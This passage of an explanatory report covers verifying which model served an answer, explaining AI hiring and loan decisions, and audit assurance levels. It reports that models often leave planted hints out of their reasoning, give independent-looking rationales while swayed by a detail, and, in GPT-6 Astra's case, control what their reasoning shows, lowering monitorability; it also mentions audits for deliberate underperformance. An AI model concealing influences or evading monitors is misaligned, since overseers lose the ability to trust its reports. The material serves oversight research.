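where s_t is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the surprisal to expect on average at that position, and σ_t² is its variance. An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first recentres the whole batch by adjusting one setting, the temperature. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what honest configurations produce.

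On 26 apparently honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also built sets of 200 answers in which a substitute model wrote about 10%. The new test caught at least 69% of these sets in 13 of 16 settings, while an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none in the settings where the researchers tried it. Under typical user settings, the new test never detected 10% substitution by an older Qwen model served from its developer's own platform, but it detected substitution by the same model from another provider 69% of the time.

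### Models without a public copy

API-TAIL's test needs the weights of the claimed model, and only the developers have the weights of GPT-6 Astra and Claude. To test companies that resell access to closed models, outsiders can use the developer's official service as the reference instead.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, each one service's version of one model, at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to chosen questions with the known response patterns of many models, and three more differed noticeably from the official version. On a medical exam, the official Gemini 2.5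 Flash scored 83.8%, while the three services' versions scored around 37%.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model is evidence of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that a low exam score alone doesn't identify the cause. They also don't extend the findings to the other 14 services. Even so, some published research has probably attributed results to a model that didn't produce them.

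Fingerprinting a model can require very little output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses answers one token long. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each has its own bias toward certain numbers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints for 16 models from ten families, including GPT and Claude.

Checking the developer itself is harder. If it served a quantised copy of its new model from the first day, outsiders would have no unquantised version to compare it with. Comparing later answers with saved early ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, can reveal a change but can't show that the launch version was the one described in the system card.

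### Committing to the weights and proving the answer

Cryptography can remove the need for a reference copy if the developer cooperates.

1. The developer calculates a short code from the weights and publishes it. Changing any weight changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find other weights with the same code. This is a cryptographic commitment. If the weights are secret, the developer mixes in random data so that the code gives nothing away about them.
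2. A user sends a prompt, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The developer also sends a proof of the statement "I hold weights that match the published code, and running them on this prompt gives this answer."
4. The user's software checks the proof against the code, the prompt and the answer.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The user therefore never sees the weights.

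Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, and each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Redoing the calculation the ordinary way takes about 10¹² multiplications. A checker can instead draw a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 3 × 10⁸. If C contains even one error, the two results agree with a probability of at most 1 in *p*, where *p* is the number of values each entry of r can take. Real systems also use random challenges, but their checkers don't need to hold the matrices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its challenges from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values.

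Producing the proof takes the most computation. *zkGPT*, a 2025 system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, worked with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An earlier system, zkLLM, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Anthropic has since built FlashProve and demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 401 billion parameters. The times below come from Solberg and Song, and the hardware differs from row to row.

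| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

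Proofs are therefore possible for a model of several hundred billion parameters, which zkLLM could not handle, but the computation they require is still an obstacle. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service takes to process the same text, GPU for GPU. A developer that proved every answer at these speeds would need dozens of times as much hardware.

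The systems also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the reply ends. However, each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models, while a company with secret weights would need something like FlashProve.

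### Why the same model gives different answers

A proof of this kind works only if the computation has exactly one correct result, and an ordinary language model's computation doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. The order can change with the hardware, the software or the number of other requests the machine is processing.

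These tiny differences sometimes change which of two nearly equal tokens the model chooses. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of simultaneous requests altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens, depending on the model and the task. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance that a 200-token answer is identical is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first different token, the two texts diverge. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with all randomness switched off, and the output never exactly matched that of their own copy of the model.

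Sable and FlashProve deal with this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, whose sums are the same in any order, but this version is a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so the loss may be tolerable. However, a developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and an auditor would have to test that version too.

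### Spot checks

The alternative is to tolerate small differences and check less. *DiFR* (2025) describes a verifier that runs a service's output through a reference copy of the model and measures how far each token differs from what the copy would have produced. Rounding causes small discrepancies, and a compressed model causes larger ones. Song reports that this method separates 4-bit copies from unmodified ones almost perfectly. The verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, so an auditor inside the company could use this method but a customer could not.

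Other schemes make the provider commit to all its intermediate results before a random draw selects which ones it must reveal, so it can't know in advance which steps will be checked. Ten random checks have a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that falsified half the steps, but less than a 10% chance of catching one that falsified 1% of them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while committing to the intermediate results takes 5.8 milliseconds and opening a sample takes even less. Each sample reveals some weights, so the sampling version wouldn't suit a closed model.

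Song, an independent researcher, combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs and lets the model run in its normal, rounded form. By default the scheme makes 315 checks, and its guarantee applies only if at least half the computation in some category is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 checks. Even with sampling, proving one reply from a model of 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore suggests committing to every reply but proving only a random 1% of them, which would roughly double the amount of computing a provider does.

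### Asking the chip to vouch for the software

Hardware attestation requires far less computation than a proof, because the machine only signs a statement about the software it is running. The software runs in a sealed part of the machine whose memory the owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works. When the sealed area starts, the processor calculates a code from the software it loads and signs that code with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, signs its own report. A remote user checks both signatures and compares the codes with those of the software that should be running.

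Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100. Throughput fell 15% with a single request, from 117 to 99 tokens per second, but only 3% with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943, which is closer to the load on a busy service.

The user no longer has to trust the developer's word, but does have to trust that the processor and GPU makers' designs work and that nobody has stolen their signing keys. Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the software behind the expected code. Otherwise, a valid signature shows only that some unknown program is running unaltered.

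Physical access is the main weakness. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, notes that the system's protections don't extend to sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its internal connections. Other attacks take less effort. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which both insert a device between the processor and its memory. The researchers who found Battering RAM described it as low-cost.

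Cloud customers mostly use sealed machines to keep out the cloud company's staff or hackers, who may never touch the hardware. When outsiders want proof of which model produced an answer, they need to guard against the developer, which may own the building and so have physical access to the machines. Placing the machines with an independent host would help, though it would be less convenient.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in which a machine receives its decryption keys only after its software passes such a check. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, they called it "just a sketch of our research", and companies in production today can still show an auditor only a log.

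### From an audit to one answer

Attestation can tie an audit to the answer a particular user receives. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a protocol for doing so. In outline, and with *h* standing for the code calculated from the weights:

1. An auditor runs its tests on the weights inside a sealed machine. The machine signs a statement that links *h*, the tests and the result.
2. The developer publishes *h* and the signed statement.
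3. A user sends a question, along with a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. A sealed machine loads the model and calculates its code. If the code isn't *h*, the machine stops. Otherwise it answers and signs a statement that links *h*, the audit result, the question and the answer.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the random number and the match with the published *h*.

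If every check passes and the hardware is sound, this answer came from the weights the auditor tested. The protocol also lets a sealed machine quantise the model and certify that the smaller copy, which has its own code, came from the original. The auditor can then test the copy customers will use.

The chain establishes only which model produced the answer. Dangerous models and models with backdoors have codes, just as harmless ones do. If the auditor's tests were weak, the proof is still reliable, but it shows only that the answer came from a weakly tested model. Song describes an extreme case, the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros. The model is nominally large but costs almost nothing to run, and every proof is still valid.

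The code *h* also doesn't cover the developer's other models. The developer may serve a different model to another customer, or to the same customer in another product, and the attestation doesn't show what the company runs internally. Users can insist on a signed statement with every answer they receive, but not with answers that go to other people. The statement would need separate codes for hidden instructions and safety filters.

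Even a tiny correction to the weights produces a new code, and the old audit no longer applies to it. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A published code would at least let users see that the weights had changed, though not whether the change mattered.

### Proofs about training

The same methods could in principle also prove that a stated training procedure, applied to a committed set of data, produced the weights with code *h*. Outsiders could then check claims they now have to take on trust, such as how much computing a training run used or whether a benchmark's questions were in the data.

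*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports some of the most recent measurements, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. With a 512-token challenge, proving the operations that the system covers took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest.

By a rough calculation, this method is far too slow to prove a whole frontier training run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 512 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model take about 4 × 10¹³ operations. California's law starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations, which is 2.5 trillion times as many. If each challenge covered all the training work on its 512 tokens and took 130.6 seconds to prove, proving an entire run of that size would take one machine about ten million years, or 100,000 machines about a century. Proving only a sample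 of the work would take far less time, as it does for single answers, but could miss small deviations.

Sealed machines could instead sign a record of the data and software used in each stage. This would cost far less but would still depend on the chip makers. Either method would show which files the developer used, but somebody would still have to examine their contents. Even a complete record would cover only one training run, and the developer could train another model on other machines without recording it.

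## Checking why a model reached a particular decision

Suppose an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, and one applicant is rejected. A signed statement from a sealed machine could prove to her which model processed her CV, but not why it ranked her below other applicants.

She might ask what the model wrote about her and what the employer did with it, whether the same model would do the same again, and which facts about her affected the decision. Good records can show what happened, and rerunning the model can show whether it would happen again. Finding the reason is harder, because an employer can keep complete records of a decision and reproduce it without learning what caused it.

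### What a log has to hold

The employer can rerun a decision only if it kept everything that went into the decision, not just the CV and the name of the model.

| What to record | Why a rerun may differ without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | The provider may have updated the model without changing its name |
| The full input: hidden instructions, job description, earlier messages, and the CV as the model received it | Other instructions can change the ranking, and software that turns a PDF into text may lose a column |
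| Settings: randomness, random seed, reasoning effort, length limits | More randomness or less reasoning can change a close decision |
| The tools the model used and what each returned | A web search for the applicant's last employer may find different pages next month |
| Everything after the output: filters, cut-off scores, human review | The model may have ranked her high enough, and a later step removed her |
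| The output itself, any reasoning text, and the time | Nobody can tell whether the rerun matches |

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, kept unusually good records for a study of models' written reasoning. For each of 41,832 runs, he saved the model's identifier, its raw reasoning and answer, the number of tokens and the time. He also set the randomness to zero and fixed the seed. His result for DeepSeek-R1 still differed greatly from an earlier study's, and he couldn't rule out that the service had updated the model between the two studies.

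Rerunning the model from a complete log won't always reproduce the same text, since rounding differences can change some tokens. The applicant mainly needs to know how often the decision comes out the same way. If the model ranks her too low in 98 of 100 reruns, the decision was stable. If it does so in only 55, chance largely decided it, and she has good grounds for complaint even though nobody has found a reason for the ranking.

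The log is also split between the employer, which has the instructions and the CV, and the developer, which has the raw reasoning and knows which version ran. The applicant has only a refusal email. Either company could edit its records after a complaint, unless it had published a code calculated from each record when the record was made, as a developer can do with a model's weights.

### Written reasoning as evidence

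A model's chain of thought is the obvious place to look for the reason behind a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used planted hints to test whether a model's chain of thought reflects what influenced its answer. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, noted its answer, then asked again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that an expert favoured it or a tag that seemed to contain the answer key. When the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

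As Young recounts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and six times with different hints. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and another model, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate was 35.5% when the hint presented the option as the model's own previous answer and 79.4% when the hint presented it as coming from a stolen answer key.

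The table shows five of the 12 models. The judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the other two columns come from a cruder search for telltale words.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (judge) | Reasoning mentions it (word search) | Final answer mentions it (word search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
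| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. That may go further than the evidence supports, because he had asked them to select one option and not to justify it. But a person who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint, whatever the cause.

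The rates also depend on how the transcripts are marked. A different procedure, which combined a word search with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same transcripts. Young thinks looser marking and more explicit hints may help explain why his figure for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly double Anthropic's.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also points out a flaw in the method, which is that a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. A model that guessed at random among four options, both with and without the hint, would switch to the hinted answer by chance in about 19% of cases (3/4 × 1/4). In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. Models rarely guess at random, but they may come close on hard questions.

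Models can produce unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. A model may answer yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, and write a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

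The chain of thought can still be useful evidence. If the text about our applicant contains the sentence "the two-year gap suggests she had a child", that is strong evidence of what went wrong. If no such sentence appears, she has learned much less. In practice, she is unlikely to find out whether it appeared, because developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave that sentence out.

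#### A newer model with less to read

Monitorability is how reliably a reader, usually another model, can infer things about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol even in tests that didn't ask it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

In OpenAI's tests, Sol read Astra's reasoning and tried to answer questions such as whether a planted hint had influenced the result. The score counts both how often the monitor spots a real influence and how often it correctly finds none, so a monitor that flags everything does badly. Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that wrote less than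 its sister model was about as easy to monitor, so brevity doesn't always have this effect.

In two of OpenAI's tests, Astra's longer reasoning was also less informative than Sol's. One test added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". A rejected applicant would face the same problem if a detail in her CV had tipped the decision but the reasoning discussed only her qualifications. However, Astra's final answers in this test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which helps people who see only the final answer.

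Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models rules about the style or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told not to think about a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so its written reasoning should still be informative on hard problems. But Astra may not need written reasoning to reject a weak CV, so the text might not show why it did.

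### Changing only the name

Another way to look for a reason is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes, ignoring the model's own explanation. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending out made-up CVs. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 CVs to a model twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, with everything else the same.

| | Accepted under a man's name | Refused under a man's name |
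|---|---|---|
| Accepted under a woman's name | 245 | 15 |
| Refused under a woman's name | 40 | 700 |

The decision is the same under both names for 945 of the CVs. Of the other 55, 40 went against the woman and 15 in her favour. If the name made no difference, the 55 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625/55 ≈ 11.4

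A value this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.001, so the tester can be fairly confident that the name affects the model's decisions. The model accepts 28.5% of the CVs under men's names and 26.0% under women's, so the estimated effect is 2.5 percentage points.

This average effect of the name doesn't explain any single refusal. The model refused 740 of the CVs under a woman's name, and it would have refused 700 of those under a man's name too. A woman who knows only that the model refused her has roughly a 5% chance of being one of the other 40, who would have passed under a man's name. A flipped decision doesn't prove that the name mattered, because the model sometimes decides differently on an identical CV. If resubmitting each CV under the same name flipped about 15 decisions in each direction, perhaps 25 of the 40 would be due to the name and the rest to chance.

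Real tests need more care and often more CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings, with one name in each pair common among Black Americans and the other common among white Americans. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, because any one name may also suggest an age or a social class. When a model compares two candidates side by side, it may favour whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which order effects, along with ties, were as large as the demographic effects the auditors wanted to measure. Testers can deal with order effects by showing the model each pair in both orders.

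Outsiders also have to guess how an employer uses the model, which can change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since replaced. The models showed very little bias when given bare CVs and an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

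Somebody who had tested only the bare CVs would have concluded that these models were unbiased. Reading the chains of thought would not have revealed the bias, because they gave neutral-sounding reasons for the biased decisions. Deleting the names does not always help either. When Karvonen and Marks removed them and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models became biased according to whether the college was historically Black.

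### Looking inside the model

Someone with white-box access can try to find the part of a model's internal activity that represents race or gender, remove it, and see whether the model's decisions change. This is a use of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Karvonen and Marks used this method on several open models, including versions of Gemma and Mistral.

At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers fed the models short texts that differed only in a person's race or gender and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction **u**. While the model read a CV, they then replaced each list of numbers **v** with

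**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**

where **v**·**u** measures how far **v** lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this edit every candidate sits at the midpoint, so the model can no longer tell the groups apart along that direction.

The edit reduced the bias to under 1% in most settings and under 2.5% in all of them. It also reduced the bias that came from the colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts, unrelated to colleges. This is causal evidence that something close to a representation of race was influencing the decisions, and the models' chains of thought had not revealed that influence.

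In principle, a developer could use the same method on one person's case. It could rerun our applicant's CV many times with and without the edit. If the model refused her much less often with the edit, her gender probably contributed to the original refusal. She would learn more about why she was refused from this than from a paired test on other people's CVs.

She would still have only a partial answer. The method can only test reasons that somebody already suspects, and the direction may carry information about more than race or gender. Editing can also damage a model. A simpler version, which set the direction to zero, left some models unable to give valid answers, and even the better version lowered Gemma-3's score on a test of general knowledge by between 1 and 3.7%. No outsider can apply the method to Astra or Claude without the developer's help.

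### Rights to an explanation

In the European Union, a refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It applies at least to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan.

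Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Under that ruling, calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. But the right may not cover the decisions of a recruiter who reads every application and forms her own view.

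The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). According to the judgment, a phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain personal details equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

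An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the firm to list other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information. The Court didn't adopt the expert's proposals. It held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the firm must explain the system even if it is complex.

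The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The Court also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that companies base on output from high-risk AI systems. The company must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 doesn't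 require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the Act's duties but did not change Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not delay began to apply on August 2, 2026, so Article 86 is formally in force. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III won't apply to uses such as hiring and credit until December 2, 2027. Those sections include Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. An employer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it yet.

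The postponed sections also contain the duties to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Until these duties apply, an applicant may not know that a system was involved, and the records she needs may be gone. An individual cannot order a company to explain a system or preserve data. The amended law gives the EU's AI Office that power over the systems it supervises directly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

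### Whether a truthful explanation is possible

A bank that refuses a loan with a frontier model's help can truthfully tell the customer which of her details it sent to the model, what it instructed the model to consider, what the model returned, and what its staff did next. A court could check all of this against a good log. This explanation may also cover most of what Article 86 requires, if an employee made the final decision and can give reasons for it.

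It is hard to establish which principles the model "actually applied". A printout of the weights and the calculation would be accurate, but nobody could understand it. The chain of thought is readable, but nobody can confirm that it describes how the model reached its decision. Asking the model afterwards why it turned the customer down doesn't help either, because it would write a new explanation from the same file, with no record of its earlier internal activity.

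The Court of Justice suggested a more promising approach when it said that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A bank can measure this for a frontier model, without knowing anything about its internals, by running a paired test on the customer's own application many times. The numbers below are invented.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 200 runs |
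|---|---|
| As submitted | 184 (92%) |
| With €6,000 less debt | 62 (31%) |
| With a different postcode | 182 (91%) |

The bank could truthfully tell this customer that her debt made a large difference and that she would probably have got the loan with €6,000 less of it, but not that her postcode played no part. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference between 92% and 91% is about 5.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

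Such tests can mislead when a person has more than one problem. If the customer's debt and her short time in her job were each enough for a refusal, changing only one would make no difference, and the bank might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It would have to change both together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly as more factors are considered. Some changes also make an application implausible, such as giving a surgeon a waiter's income, and that may itself affect the model's decision.

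The bank also needs the version of the model that made the decision. If the developer has withdrawn it by the time the customer complains, the bank can only test a different model. The bank must explain the decision, but the developer controls the evidence, so a careful bank would run the tests when it makes the decision or get the developer to promise continued access. It is also unclear whether courts will accept refusal rates from repeated runs as an explanation, since the Court's suggestion concerned a conventional credit score.

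Companies can avoid much of the problem by giving the model a smaller job. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a short computer program and the program works out the answer. A bank could have a model extract the customer's income and debts from her documents, and the bank would then apply a written rule to those figures. The rule would be the true reason for the refusal, and the customer could check the figures against her own papers. Young notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into a program. An employer couldn't use it to get a model's overall judgement of a candidate.

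## Audits with access to non-public information

Outsiders need Anthropic's permission to edit Claude's internal activity, read its raw reasoning or find out who objected to its release. Developers have begun to grant some access of this kind. Since 2025, outside evaluators have read unredacted safety reports, questioned staff and worked inside a developer's offices.

### What deeper access adds

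If the developer switches off a model's filters, a tester can see what the model would do for someone who got past them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend testing "helpful-only" models, versions without the usual training to refuse, because these show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. If a helpful-only version fails at a dangerous task, that is much better evidence of safety than refusals from the standard version.

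Auditors can use internal records to examine the developer's conduct. They can check a complete log of test runs to see whether the published results were typical, and read minutes and messages to learn what staff knew when they approved a release. Interviews help auditors judge how far to trust these documents, which depends on who wrote them and what that person stood to gain. For example, an employee who ticked every box on a checklist may explain that she had ten minutes to do it.

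### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a particular audit supports. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe.

In the table, each level includes the access of the levels above it.

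| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with output probabilities and reasoning text; filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
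| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; looking for deliberate underperformance | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and internal activity of all models; training data; continuing access to internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
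| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware, with records that reveal tampering | Unannounced inspections; several independent teams; dismantling sample chips; rewards for whistleblowers | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with what they called very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

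Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can find carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. But they can examine only a sample, and they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

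Suppose a company runs 60 safety tests and misreports three of them. An auditor who reruns ten tests chosen at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the three. If the company can influence which ten the auditor picks, the chance may be zero.

An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, although Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such a party and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. One suggested use is checking whether the United States and China are following an agreement on AI safety.

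### True findings that mislead

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. The error is to treat a part, or a simplified version, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

An auditor may examine the wrong model, a problem called portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools. An auditor might find the company's public chatbot well controlled while staff use a newer model with fewer filters and permission to change the company's own code.

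Configuration drift occurs when the auditor examines the right model but the system around it later changes. A developer might add a web-search tool a week after the audit, or relax a filter that had been blocking too many harmless requests.

Testing each part of a system separately can also give the wrong answer about whether the whole is safe. A model may refuse to write a piece of malicious software in one conversation, but a user may be able to get the components, each harmless on its own, from several conversations. Conversely, strong controls may make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe to use.

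The fourth error is to assume that a company is secure because its product is. A developer may check every customer's identity, limit how fast customers can send requests and watch for abuse, yet store the weights on poorly protected machines, where a thief could copy them. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

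To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors need to know about hardware partly because an undisclosed model needs hardware to run on. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company's records leave 3% of that unexplained, the gap is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ at which California's law starts to apply.

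An auditor with reliable records could therefore rule out a hidden training run large enough to fall under the law, if the developer had no other chips. A smaller run could still go undetected. Keeping such records accurate is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use on trust.

### A weapons threshold at each level

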